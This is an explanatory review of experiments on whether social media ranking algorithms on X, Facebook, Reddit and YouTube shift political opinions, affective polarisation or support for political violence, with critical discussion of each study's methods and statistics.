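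Even if the asymmetry is real, it might be due to differences between the users rather than to the algorithm. X's default was the algorithmic feed, so everyone who started the experiment on the chronological feed had at some point chosen it. These users were more likely than other participants to have a degree (63% against 56%) and to use X for serious news (73% against 68%), and they were a little older. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such traits and got similar results. They also used the traits to predict each person's starting feed. The effects differed significantly depending on the feed people had actually used, but not on the predicted one.

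These checks cover only what the researchers measured. They acknowledge that someone who likes to be in control might both choose a chronological feed and react unusually to posts from strangers. Random assignment doesn't rule this out, because nobody randomised the feed people used before the trial.

The table of opinions contains some evidence for the researchers' interpretation. After seven weeks, people who had turned the algorithm on gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along, as would be expected if the algorithm had already changed its regular users' opinions. The effect would then also have to reach its full size within weeks and stop growing, which is possible but a convenient assumption. The similarity could be a coincidence, because the two groups differ in other ways.

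Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, so many of the people on the chronological feed in 2023 had probably used the algorithm before. If its effects last, these people should already have shown some of them, and turning it on again should have changed their opinions less. Turning it on may still have had an effect because the algorithm had changed since they left it, or because its effects do eventually fade.

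### Nobody turned it on and then off

Several accounts of the trial describe people returning to a chronological feed, which didn't happen in it. According to *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (Nature Asia, 2026), the effects "are shown to persist even after users return to a chronological feed". Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at QUT in Australia, writes that new following patterns endured after people switched back.

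The trial did not directly test whether changes in opinions and follows last after the algorithm is turned off. Those who turned it on kept it on until the final survey. Those who turned it off had been using it before the trial began, and there is no record of their opinions or follows from before they first used it. Persistence is therefore inferred from two different groups of people. The inference is reasonable because the new follows showed up in the chronological feeds, but a direct test would turn the algorithm on for seven weeks and then return a random half of the users to the chronological feed for another seven. Zhuravskaya told T-invariant that the trial can't establish how long the effect lasts.

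### Why a shift to the right isn't a filter bubble

A filter bubble gives each person more of what they already like, so it should push Democrats to the left and Republicans to the right. An algorithm that favours one side's material should push everyone in the same direction, if it pushes them at all. The invented scores below, from −100 (very liberal) to 100 (very conservative), show how these two effects would look in a trial.

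| | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Filter bubble | −55 | 55 | 0 | 110 |
| Everyone moves right | −45 | 55 | 5 | 100 |
| Only Republicans move right | −50 | 55 | 2.5 | 105 |

A perfectly symmetrical filter bubble doesn't move the average, so a trial that measured only the average would miss it. Gauthier and colleagues found that the average did change, and their results look most like the bottom row. Republicans and independents moved to the right, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Zhuravskaya's explanation is that it's hard to convince people of something they are sure is false, so conservative posts mostly persuade those already open to them.

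On this reading, the algorithm could still drive the parties apart on policy by strengthening one side's message. But an algorithm that enclosed Democrats in liberal material should have shifted their opinions too.

The researchers warn, however, that the sample is too small to compare the parties reliably. Democrats also had almost no room to move left on the question about the investigations into Trump, because extremely few of them objected to begin with.

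The content of the feeds is better evidence, and it mostly counts against a filter bubble. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' feeds on the chronological setting and 9.3% on the algorithmic one, so the algorithm made their feeds slightly less one-sided. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. Democrats' political feeds were overwhelmingly liberal on either setting, which suggests they had built an echo chamber by choosing whom to follow. But the algorithm boosted activists from each group's own side more than activists from the other side, as a filter bubble would.

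Another study of X, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, also found that the algorithm promotes posts that conflict with users' values. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports that the mismatch was greater for left-leaning users. The researchers suspect that people reply to posts they dislike in order to argue, and that the algorithm treats these replies as signs of interest. The study examined the feeds of 715 American users, according to 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026). The findings are consistent with the trial, in which Democrats saw additional conservative posts, but they don't show how such posts affect attitudes.

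A steady push in one direction could in principle radicalise some people without a filter bubble, but the opinions that changed in this trial were not extreme. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the people who never used the algorithm during the trial already held them, and someone can distrust Zelensky or the prosecutors of Donald Trump without supporting violence.

### Does this explain the Facebook results?

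Gauthier and colleagues think their mechanism helps to explain why switching Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed in 2020 had no detectable effect on attitudes. If the algorithms had already influenced whom people followed, turning them off would have come too late. They add that people who leave a platform also stop seeing the accounts they follow there, which may be why deactivation trials have found some political effects. In the 2020 deactivation trial, leaving Facebook reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although the result missed the threshold its researchers had set in advance.

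The argument is plausible, but the Facebook results can't confirm it. Turning off the algorithm would have no effect if it had already influenced users years earlier, or if it had never influenced them at all. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need Facebook users who had never had the algorithm, and there were few of them by 2020. The mechanism may also be weaker on Facebook, because users follow many friends and relatives, whom they are unlikely to have found through political posts.

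Differences between the platforms could be enough to explain the results. Clementson (2026) compares the two trials in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* and concludes that persuasion varies with the platform, the population and the moment. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, likewise calls the trials complementary in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He thinks X's algorithm promotes whatever content engages people, which happened to be conservative in the US in 2023 but might favour another side elsewhere.

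Other experts judged the trial rigorous but disagreed mainly about how much the result matters. Möller considers the effects small and typical of the media, which change what issues people find important more easily than they change people's values or party loyalties. Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo, writing for Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that small shifts add up because about 21% of American adults say they use X, including many journalists and politicians.

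X has changed its algorithm since the trial. It has published the code of a newer feed that relies mainly on AI, but Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that the release doesn't appear to include the weightings that determine which posts come first. So outsiders can't tell from the code whether the feed still favours conservative activists. Nobody seems to have published a formal reply to the trial or a reanalysis, though the researchers have released their anonymised data and code.

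## Does re-ranking the feed reduce hostility or support for violence?

Re-ranking a feed can make people slightly less hostile to the other party, but researchers have found no sign that it makes them less willing to justify political violence. In two trials around the 2024 US presidential election, researchers left the platforms' algorithms running and changed which posts appeared at the top. Affective polarisation moved by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale. In the larger trial, researchers also asked about partisan violence, a measure of cognitive radicalisation, and detected no effect.

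### Why researchers kept the algorithm

In earlier trials on Facebook and X, researchers switched ranking off or changed the balance of sources without detectably changing affective polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues consider these treatments too diffuse, because a chronological feed or one with more cross-cutting sources can contain both calm argument and demagoguery. They proposed instead that algorithms polarise people by showing them content that is itself polarising. Testing this in a live feed requires software that can judge what a post means within seconds, which large language models have made practical.

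According to the filter bubble theory, seeing too narrow a range of posts makes people hostile, so a Democrat who sees only Democrats' posts should grow more hostile even if the posts are mild. Re-ranking by content tests a different hypothesis, that hostile posts themselves make people more hostile. If that is right, a post calling Republicans traitors should affect her in much the same way whether the software picked it for her or showed it to everyone. Re-ranking can test the effect of content because the platform continues to personalise both groups' feeds.

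Even if a feed's content causes the harm, personalisation could still contribute by supplying that content. If a user lingers over insults, the software may show her more of them.

### Ten days with more or less hostility on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. All were Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were about politics or social issues.

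A language model checked each political post for eight features taken from the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers classed posts with at least four of these features as expressing "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity". Such posts, called hostile posts below, made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

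After three days without changes, the researchers altered the feeds for a week. For one group, a browser extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. It deleted none of them because the team was wary of censorship, co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University. For another group, the extension added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. Each group had a separate comparison group with an unaltered feed.

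The main outcome was the feeling thermometer, the temperature question on which 100 is warmest. Piccardi and colleagues used only the rating of the other party instead of the gap between the two parties' ratings. The gap can shrink without people warming to the other party. For example, if someone rates her own party 80 and the other party 30, the gap is 50, but it falls to 45 if she lowers her own party's rating to 75.

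The table shows the difference from the comparison group, with 95% confidence intervals for the thermometer.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including comparison group | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the trial | +2.1 degrees (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 degrees (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 degrees (−4.5 to −0.6) |
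| Anger, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

Both confidence intervals for warmth after the trial come close to zero, so either result would be weak evidence on its own. But warmth moved in opposite directions in the two groups, as it should if the hypothesis is correct, so chance is a less likely explanation. Piccardi and colleagues found no sign that Democrats and Republicans reacted differently.

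Oddly, a 91% cut and a 23% increase had effects of similar size. Imprecise estimates may explain this, since the intervals include true effects of +3.6 and −0.9 degrees. Or the inserted posts may have had an especially strong effect because they came from the participant's own side. Inserting them made feeds both more hostile and more like-minded, which is the closest this trial comes to a filter bubble. To separate the effects of these two changes, researchers would have to insert friendly like-minded posts into a third group's feeds.

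The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers measured warmth only once after the trial, a day later, so nobody knows how long that change lasted. Some of the re-ranked posts expressed support for violence, but the thermometer measured how participants felt about their opponents, not whether they would justify violence against them.

Piccardi and colleagues' result is compatible with the trial of chronological feeds by Guess and colleagues, although the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello says it appears to contradict that trial in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*. Facebook's chronological feed contained less incivility but more politics, and it changed much else, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of one kind of post. On the same page, Walter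 Quattrociocchi similarly distinguishes changing people's ideological exposure, which often does little, from targeting animosity, which has a measurable effect.

### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political groups, and a panel of judges helped to choose three. The team added two of its own, which used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped to fund the tests of those two. They tested all five on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people, about 2,700 of whom kept the platforms' usual ranking.

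Across the five rankings combined, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations (s.d.), with an interval from about −0.051 to −0.003. This measure combines the thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. The gap on the thermometer alone fell by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, but that estimate is less certain, with an interval from about −3.0 to just above zero.

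The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed because they became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, though neither change was statistically significant. Greater goodwill towards opponents therefore seems to explain only part of the improvement.

The evidence for the overall fall is moderate. Its p-value is about 0.02, and the researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, so a strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. But the estimates for all five rankings are in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of similar size with a different method.

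The table gives the results in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those significant at the 5% level. A negative number means less polarisation, less support for violence or a worse experience.

| Ranking | Affective polarisation | Support for partisan violence | User experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Moves constructive posts up and toxic posts down | −0.042* | 0.014 | −0.016 |
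| Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | 0.030 | −0.064* |
| Replaces political posts with ones that both parties should value | −0.011 | 0.021 | −0.010 |
| Adds news from 95 reliable outlets of varied leanings | −0.044* | 0.036 | −0.068* |
| All five together | −0.027* | 0.020 | −0.038* |

These estimates are too imprecise to rank the five algorithms. Each has a standard error of nearly 0.02 s.d., and the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish the version that moved toxic posts down from the one that only moved constructive posts up. Demoting outrage could plausibly explain the effects, but this is unproven.

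The software with the largest estimated effect on polarisation was personalised, adding news stories that resembled what each user had recently been shown. The ranking with the smallest effect drew its new posts from one pool shared by all users. A personalised feed can evidently still reduce hostility. But the two rankings also differed in content, so comparing them doesn't show whether personalisation helps or harms.

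### What the calmer feeds cost

People with re-ranked feeds scored worse on an index of their experiences on social media. The index covers whether, in the past two weeks, they had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, been affected negatively by something or seen content that was bad for the world. Most of the decline came from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news upsets people, that surprising posts can be unpleasant, and that inserted posts may displace ones users value. Adding news didn't improve people's knowledge of the news.

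Re-ranking the feed barely changed how long people spent on the platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. A company could therefore adopt some of these rankings without much commercial loss, although users might reasonably object to a less pleasant feed if the benefit is too small to notice.

### How much of people's social media the trial reached

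The extension worked only in desktop browsers, and recruits had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. Even so, it recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes of use a day across the three platforms, apparently counting days when people didn't use them. The treatment therefore affected only a small part of most participants' media use.

The changes also ran for less time than the trial. The extension lasted from September 2024 to February 2025, but the last survey was in mid-January, three to four months after most of the changes began. On Facebook, the three rankings that added posts didn't start until 21 October, two weeks before the election.

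Recruitment firms approached more than 250,000 people to find the final sample. The team had hoped that as many as 12,000 would complete the last survey, over three times the number who did, and suspects that some dropped out because they were confused about payment. Only 53% of the 9,386 participants answered any survey after the changes began, so the before-and-after comparisons of attitudes cover roughly 5,000 people. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

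Much of the effect may have come from X. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X before the changes, the fall in polarisation shrank to 0.015 s.d. and was no longer significant. But the fall stayed at 0.027 s.d. when they left out only people who had used X for more than five minutes a week, so the pattern is unclear.

### What happened to support for violence

The trial by Stray and colleagues is one of the few in which researchers changed people's feeds and asked directly about political violence. Their index combines two questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 100:

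- When, if ever, is it OK for members of your party to send threatening and intimidating messages to the other party's leaders?
- How much do you feel it is justified for members of your party to use violence in advancing their political goals these days?

The paper's supplement gives two versions of the question about justified violence. In the definition of the index, the question is about violence by the respondent's own party, but in the full questionnaire it is about violence by the other party. The second version may be a typing error, since a neighbouring question in the questionnaire also mixes up the parties. If participants saw that version, the index partly measures tolerance of violence by opponents.

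The wording has other weaknesses. The question about justified violence is the vague kind that Westwood and colleagues criticised. The other question is about threats, which someone might excuse while opposing any physical attack.

With all five rankings combined, support for partisan violence rose by 0.020 s.d. (standard error 0.018). The 95% interval runs from about −0.015 to 0.055, which is compatible with no effect, a very small fall or a slightly larger rise, but rules out even a modest average reduction over these few months. People's beliefs about how far their opponents support violence didn't detectably change either.

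Four of the five rankings had estimates above zero, but these estimates aren't independent. The researchers compared every ranking with the same control group, so if that group happened to give slightly low answers, all five estimates would be too high.

The ranking that added news had both the largest fall in polarisation and the largest estimated rise in support for violence, though the rise could easily be due to chance.

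The trial also can't refute Piazza's argument that hostility makes violence more acceptable, because hostility fell by only 0.027 standard deviations (s.d.). If a fall of 1 s.d. in hostility lowered support for violence by 0.1 s.d., the expected fall in support would be about 0.003 s.d. A change had to reach about 0.035 s.d. to be statistically significant.

A large change in a few people can also have little effect on the average, and in research on extremism those few could matter more than everyone else in the sample. Suppose answers have an s.d. of 20 points and a new ranking lowers the score of one person in 200 by 50 points. The average would fall by 0.25 points, or 0.0125 s.d., which is inside the interval.

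### Hiding toxic posts or political leaders

Some researchers hide content instead of re-ranking it. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, and randomly assigned about half to use an extension for six weeks. The extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which reduced the average toxicity of what its users saw by 73%. These users spent 9% less time on Facebook, and their own posts became less toxic.

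The researchers' final survey covered well-being, how toxic people found various statements and how much they valued the extension. It didn't cover political attitudes, so this trial provides no evidence about affective polarisation or support for violence. The arm in which Stray and colleagues moved toxic posts down comes closer to providing that evidence, although it also promoted constructive posts.

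Toxicity is a poor measure of extremism. Toxicity-scoring software estimates how many people would call a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. It can detect some polite insults, but may score swearing too highly. A filter based on these scores could hide a football fan's abuse of a referee while still showing a polite argument for assassinating a politician.

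*The Elite Effect*, a 2026 preprint by Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, reports an experiment that made politicians less prominent in people's X feeds. In autumn 2024, the researchers used Twilly, a mobile app they had built to display a person's X timeline. For one group, the app hid posts by political leaders and other members of the political elite. For another, it also hid posts that mentioned them. The researchers report that both groups saw less material from unreliable sources and became less susceptible to misinformation.

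Affective polarisation didn't detectably change. *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect* reports estimated increases of 0.14 s.d. (interval −0.05 to 0.34) for hiding leaders' posts and 0.10 s.d. (−0.09 to 0.30) for also hiding mentions of them. Only 648 people, about half of those who started, took the final survey, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found. The listed outcomes don't include support for political violence.

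A more serious problem is that Jaidka and colleagues recruited the control group in an earlier phase than the two treatment groups, during an election season. They randomly assigned later recruits to one of the two treatments, but did not randomly assign anyone between treatment and control. Differences from the control group, including the encouraging ones on misinformation, may therefore partly reflect when people joined. The researchers adjusted for recruitment phase and personal characteristics, but adjustment can't fully separate the effect of treatment from the effect of timing when all control participants come from one phase and all treated participants from another.

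Hiding these posts also reduced the number of posts people saw more than it changed the mix. Left-leaning participants saw an average of 586 posts a day in the control group and 433 when the app hid leaders' posts, but 6.8% of posts were political in both groups.

### Do small effects matter at scale?

Stray and colleagues argue that a small effect is worth having if a platform can produce it for everyone and sustain it. They cite a review in which attempts to reduce polarisation shifted the feeling thermometer by an average of 5.4 degrees. Most of those attempts were one-off exercises, which are hard to repeat for millions of people and may not have lasting effects, whereas a change to an algorithm reaches every user at once. They also expect larger effects if a whole platform changed, because people would see calmer posts from one another and popular accounts would have a reason to write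 them.

To convey the size of the effects, both teams compare them with the long rise in American polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues equate a change of 2.1 degrees with about three years of that rise, and Stray and colleagues equate 1.5 degrees with about two and a half. These comparisons are generous. Stray and colleagues' more reliable result is the index, which fell by 0.027 s.d. At the rate of 0.021 s.d. a year that Allcott and colleagues cite, that equals little more than one year of the rise. A change in survey answers over a week also may not reverse years of accumulated hostility, even if the number of degrees is the same.

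The argument that small effects add up across a large platform is still reasonable for hostility, but it is much weaker for extremism. Suppose that 100 million people use a platform and 2.9% of them support political violence, the median estimate that Westwood and colleagues published in 2022. If a new ranking led one in a hundred of those supporters to change their minds, there would be 29,000 fewer. But a small harmful effect would add up in the same way, and the only estimate of the effect on support for violence is slightly in the harmful direction. Stray and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence connecting affective polarisation with political violence.

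A much larger trial could narrow the uncertainty. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 1.7 million people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.003 standard deviations in support for violence. Independent researchers who must persuade people to install an extension can't recruit nearly that many, but a large platform could.

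## Do filter bubbles built for an experiment make people more extreme?

Researchers have also run the test in reverse, by building a filter bubble for a randomly chosen group and giving everyone else balanced or unpersonalised material. In short sessions, these bubbles changed what people watched and read. They sometimes made opinions on a single policy slightly more extreme, but had no detectable effect on affective polarisation. None of the researchers measured support for political violence.

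### Why build a bubble?

A trial that switches personalisation off can show whether broader feeds make people's attitudes less extreme, but not whether narrower feeds make them more extreme. The two effects needn't be symmetrical. On X, for example, turning the algorithm on changed people's opinions but turning it off didn't.

Researchers who build their own site can briefly narrow what people see without changing anyone's real feed. But participants have used real feeds for years. If someone's own YouTube page is already one-sided, half an hour of one-sided videos may have little further effect.

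### Five videos on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, report four experiments with 8,883 Americans. Three of them tested filter bubbles, one using videos about gun control and two using videos about the minimum wage. They worked as follows:

1. Participants answered questions about the policy. The researchers used the answers to divide them into liberal, moderate and conservative thirds.
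2. A week later, participants opened a site that resembled YouTube and saw a first video. Liberals got a liberal video and conservatives got a conservative one, while moderates got one or the other at random.
3. The site offered four real YouTube videos on the same topic. With slanted recommendations, three of the four took the same side as the video just shown. With balanced recommendations, two did.
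4. Participants chose a video, had to watch at least 30 seconds of it, and then chose again from four more. They could see up to five videos in all.
5. They answered the policy questions again straight afterwards.

The average session lasted 23 minutes. An earlier draft, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), explains where the gun videos came from. The researchers started with one video from Fox News and one from The Atlantic, followed YouTube's recommendations to about 78,000 others, and kept relevant ones of up to ten minutes.

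The main outcome was an index of policy opinions from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The gun-control version included questions about banning assault weapons and handguns. The researchers also measured affective polarisation and trust in the media.

The site based its recommendations only on the last video watched, not on anyone's viewing history. It therefore imitated the narrowness that personalisation might produce, without actually personalising the recommendations.

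### How narrow the bubble was

Three of the four recommended videos shared the slant of the last video watched, whatever the viewer's own politics, so a viewer's diet was not necessarily 75% one-sided. If a conservative picked the one liberal video on offer, the next set of four leaned liberal. The table shows how often someone clicking at random would land on a video from the same side as the first.

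| Choice | Slanted recommendations | Balanced recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 50% |
| Second | 62.5% | 50% |
| Third | 56% | 50% |
| Fourth | 53% | 50% |
| Average | 62% | 50% |

The second figure, 62.5%, is the chance of staying on the original side both times (75% × 75%) plus the chance of leaving and then coming back (25% × 25%).

The average gap of 12 percentage points is also the figure Liu and colleagues give for random clicking. Slanted recommendations lowered the share of liberal videos among conservatives' choices by 12 points, but raised it among liberals' choices by only 6. Over four choices, the bubble replaced about half of one video for conservatives and a quarter of one for liberals.

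Whichever recommendations they got, liberals and conservatives also chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than chance would predict. They couldn't always tell which side a video was on. In a separate test, people guessed a video's leaning from the recommendation page better than chance, but liberal videos about guns were particularly hard to identify.

### What happened to opinions

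Each of the three experiments measured the effect of slanted recommendations on the policy opinions of liberals, conservatives and two groups of moderates, making 12 comparisons in total. Two of the 12 effects were statistically significant. Conservatives moved 0.03 further in a conservative direction on the 0-to-1 index, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 in the same direction.

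Both results came from the minimum-wage experiment that recruited through YouGov, and both are in the direction the filter bubble theory predicts. The other minimum-wage experiment, which recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, found neither effect. Its analysis covered fewer people (1,679 against 2,715), so it may have missed the effects. In an exploratory analysis suggested by a reviewer, the researchers also reanalysed individual questions and found patterns consistent with slanted recommendations changing how conservatives understood the minimum wage.

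The other ten comparisons are fairly precise. The experiments had an 80% chance of detecting effects of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment, which implies 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.03 either side of each estimate. For conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the interval ended at 0.04. An effect of that size would equal 16% of them moving one step in a conservative direction on every five-point question.

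The researchers detected no effect of slanted recommendations on affective polarisation.

### Could so small a change have shown up?

Liu and colleagues argue that their experiments could have detected an effect of the recommendations, because they detected an effect of the first video. Among moderates who got slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one.

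But changing the first video was a much bigger treatment. The table shows an estimate of how many of the five videos each comparison changed, assuming people clicked at random.

| Comparison | Videos changed, out of five | Policy opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted or balanced recommendations | 0.5 | Two small effects in 12 comparisons |
| Conservative or liberal first video, then balanced recommendations | 1 | No discernible difference |
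| Conservative or liberal first video, then slanted recommendations | 1.9 | Slight shift towards the first video's side |

Suppose changing 1.9 videos moved opinions by 0.08, which is within the range the researchers describe, and the effect was proportional to the number of videos changed. Changing half a video would then move opinions by about 0.02, at the edge of what the experiments could reliably detect. The results are therefore consistent with videos persuading people a little, but the recommendations changing too few videos for the effect to show.

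The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment that imitates a rabbit hole. The researchers gave 1,032 people a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so, with no choice about what came next. Increasing extremity had no detectable effect on opinions, although the side the videos took again influenced moderates. If the groups were equal in size, each comparison among liberals or conservatives involved only about 170 people per sequence, and each comparison among moderates involved about half as many.

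None of the videos promoted terrorism, and the researchers avoided white nationalism, pro-ISIS videos and vaccine scepticism for ethical reasons. CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania lab involved in the work, mentions a small group of people who actively seek out extreme content. The researchers didn't identify such a group in the experiments or test how it would react.

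### News about migration in Germany and the United States

In *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test* (2025), Ludwig, Müller and colleagues built a bubble that used information about each person. They collected thousands of real articles about migration from 39 German and 45 American outlets, ranging from mainstream newspapers to partisan sites such as Breitbart. About 1,500 people in each country rated some of the articles, and from these ratings the researchers learned what left-wing, centrist, right-wing and politically uninterested readers liked.

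In the main experiments, 1,786 Germans and 1,306 Americans used one of three recommenders:

- The bubble recommended articles that people with similar politics had liked, as well as articles resembling those the participant had already chosen.
- The balanced recommender also used earlier choices, but drew half its suggestions from articles liked by people with different politics.
- The control version recommended articles at random.

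Participants saw six headlines with the opening words of each article, chose one to read, and then saw six more. They read four or five articles in a single session (both numbers appear in the paper). The control version made no predictions, so this experiment comes closer than the YouTube experiments to comparing personalisation with no personalisation.

The bubble was also much narrower. Of the five articles American left-wingers read, an average of 4.5 had been endorsed by people like them, compared with 1.2 under random selection. For German left-wingers, the figures were 2.8 and 1.2.

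The researchers measured affective polarisation and how far people's views on immigration lay from the midpoint, which is a measure of ideological extremity on one issue. Their model allowed the effects to vary with how far people placed themselves from the political centre. The table shows the effects at each end of that range, compared with random articles, as estimated from the model's coefficients. Positive numbers mean more polarisation.

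| Recommender and outcome | Germany, centre | Germany, far left or right | US, centre | US, far left or right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble: extremity on immigration (s.d.) | +0.2* | −0.1 | +0.2* | 0.0 |
| Bubble: affective polarisation (points out of 100) | −3.1 | +0.3 | +4.4 | −0.8 |
| Balanced: extremity on immigration (s.d.) | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Balanced: affective polarisation (points out of 100) | −5.5* | +2.3 | −2.8 | +3.9 |

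An asterisk marks a statistically significant coefficient for the recommender. That coefficient applies to someone with an extremity score of zero, but the researchers describe a scale that starts at 1, so the test does not quite measure the effect on centrists. The coefficient for the bubble's effect on immigration views was 0.17 scale points in both countries, with a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.31 in Germany and 0.01 to 0.33 in the US.

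Getting the same result in two countries makes chance a less likely explanation. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that the bubble made only moderates more extreme, but the evidence that the effect was limited to moderates is weak. They based that conclusion on graphs, and the interaction between the bubble and extremity wasn't statistically significant in either country.

It's also uncertain whether agreeable articles caused the change. The "moderates" were people who put themselves near the middle of the left–right scale, so the bubble mostly gave them articles that other centrists or uninterested people had liked. It's unclear why those articles would push anyone away from the middle on immigration. Perhaps popular articles are more persuasive than random ones, whatever their politics.

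Comparing the bubble with the balanced recommender would help, because both recommended popular articles. The bubble's coefficients for immigration views were larger by 0.09 in Germany and 0.12 in the US, but with standard errors of about 0.07 or 0.08, those differences could easily be due to chance. The two recommenders also differed less than planned. Except among right-wingers, people read about as many articles endorsed by their own group with the balanced recommender as with the bubble.

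The bubble had no significant effect on affective polarisation in either country, but the intervals are wide, particularly in the US, where the estimate was 5.5 points with an interval from about −3 to 14. In Germany, the balanced recommender reduced affective polarisation among moderates, while the researchers report that it polarised people with more extreme politics. The difference in effect between the two groups was significant.

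### When "extremism" means clicks

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) reports an experiment on ranking in which personalisation combined with rewards for engagement increased "audience extremism". This term describes which articles people click on.

The researchers showed 1,534 Americans four lists of news articles, one each on immigration, climate change, vaccination and gender policies. Each list had ten articles about the same event. Participants clicked on one article per list and said whether they would like or share it on social media. Their choices then changed the order that later participants saw.

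In the neutral version, everyone shared one ranking and each click earned an article one point. In the other version, left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants had separate rankings, and a click earned an article 101 points instead of one if the reader also liked or shared it.

Each article had a score from −2 (left) to 2 (right), based on its outlet. Audience extremism is the average distance of the clicked articles' scores from zero. For example, if four people click on articles scored −2, 0, 1 and 2, it is (2 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.25.

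When the ranking was personalised and rewarded engagement, audience extremism rose on all four topics, significantly on all but climate change. Left-wing and right-wing participants clicked about 20% more often on the most partisan articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news.

D'Ignazi and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. In an earlier test with 432 people, about half of those with strong views liked or shared what they clicked on, compared with 30 to 40% of moderates and centrists. When engagement earns extra points, the articles that people with strong views favour therefore rise in the ranking. Clicks increase by about 9% per place, so the top article would attract roughly twice as many as an equally appealing one in tenth place. People with more moderate views then click on partisan articles because they come across them first.

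People can click on more extreme articles without changing their minds. A mildly left-wing reader might click on a strongly left-wing article because it is at the top, disagree with it and leave with the same views. The researchers say they studied consumption, not changes in attitudes. "Extreme" is also a loose label here, since it covers outlets that the website Ground News classes as "left" or "right" as well as those it calls "far left".

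The experiment also doesn't show that personalisation was responsible. Personalisation and the reward for engagement changed together, so either could have caused the rise, or both may have been needed. The researchers separated them only in computer simulations. There, each raised audience extremism, and personalisation had the stronger effect on the gap between what left-wing and right-wing users clicked. Separating them with real people would require two more groups, one with personalisation alone and one with the reward alone.

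The statistical evidence is also weaker than you would expect from 1,534 participants, because people who used the same ranking influenced one another's choices, and there were only three independent rankings for each topic and version. The pattern held when the researchers grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, but three rankings per version are too few for a significant result on any one topic.

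An experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues did measure beliefs. In its first stage, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, evaluated 72 short posts on six topics. The University of Copenhagen reports that alternative ranking algorithms can help people form more accurate and less polarised beliefs, so rankings can affect beliefs as well as clicks, at least on an experimental platform.

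### What a short session can rule out

| | YouTube-like site | Migration news | Popularity rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Up to five videos, about 23 minutes | Four or five articles | One click on each of four topics |
| Comparison | Balanced recommendations | Random articles | One shared ranking based on clicks |
| Realism | Real videos and a familiar layout, but one topic | Real articles, without pictures or outlet names | Real articles, labelled left, centre or right |
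| Outcome | Policy opinions and affective polarisation | Views on immigration and affective polarisation | Which articles people click on |

The narrower bubble had the clearer effect on opinions. Its narrowness may explain the difference, but the experiments also differed in topic, medium and comparison group. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the narrowness of a bubble in steps.

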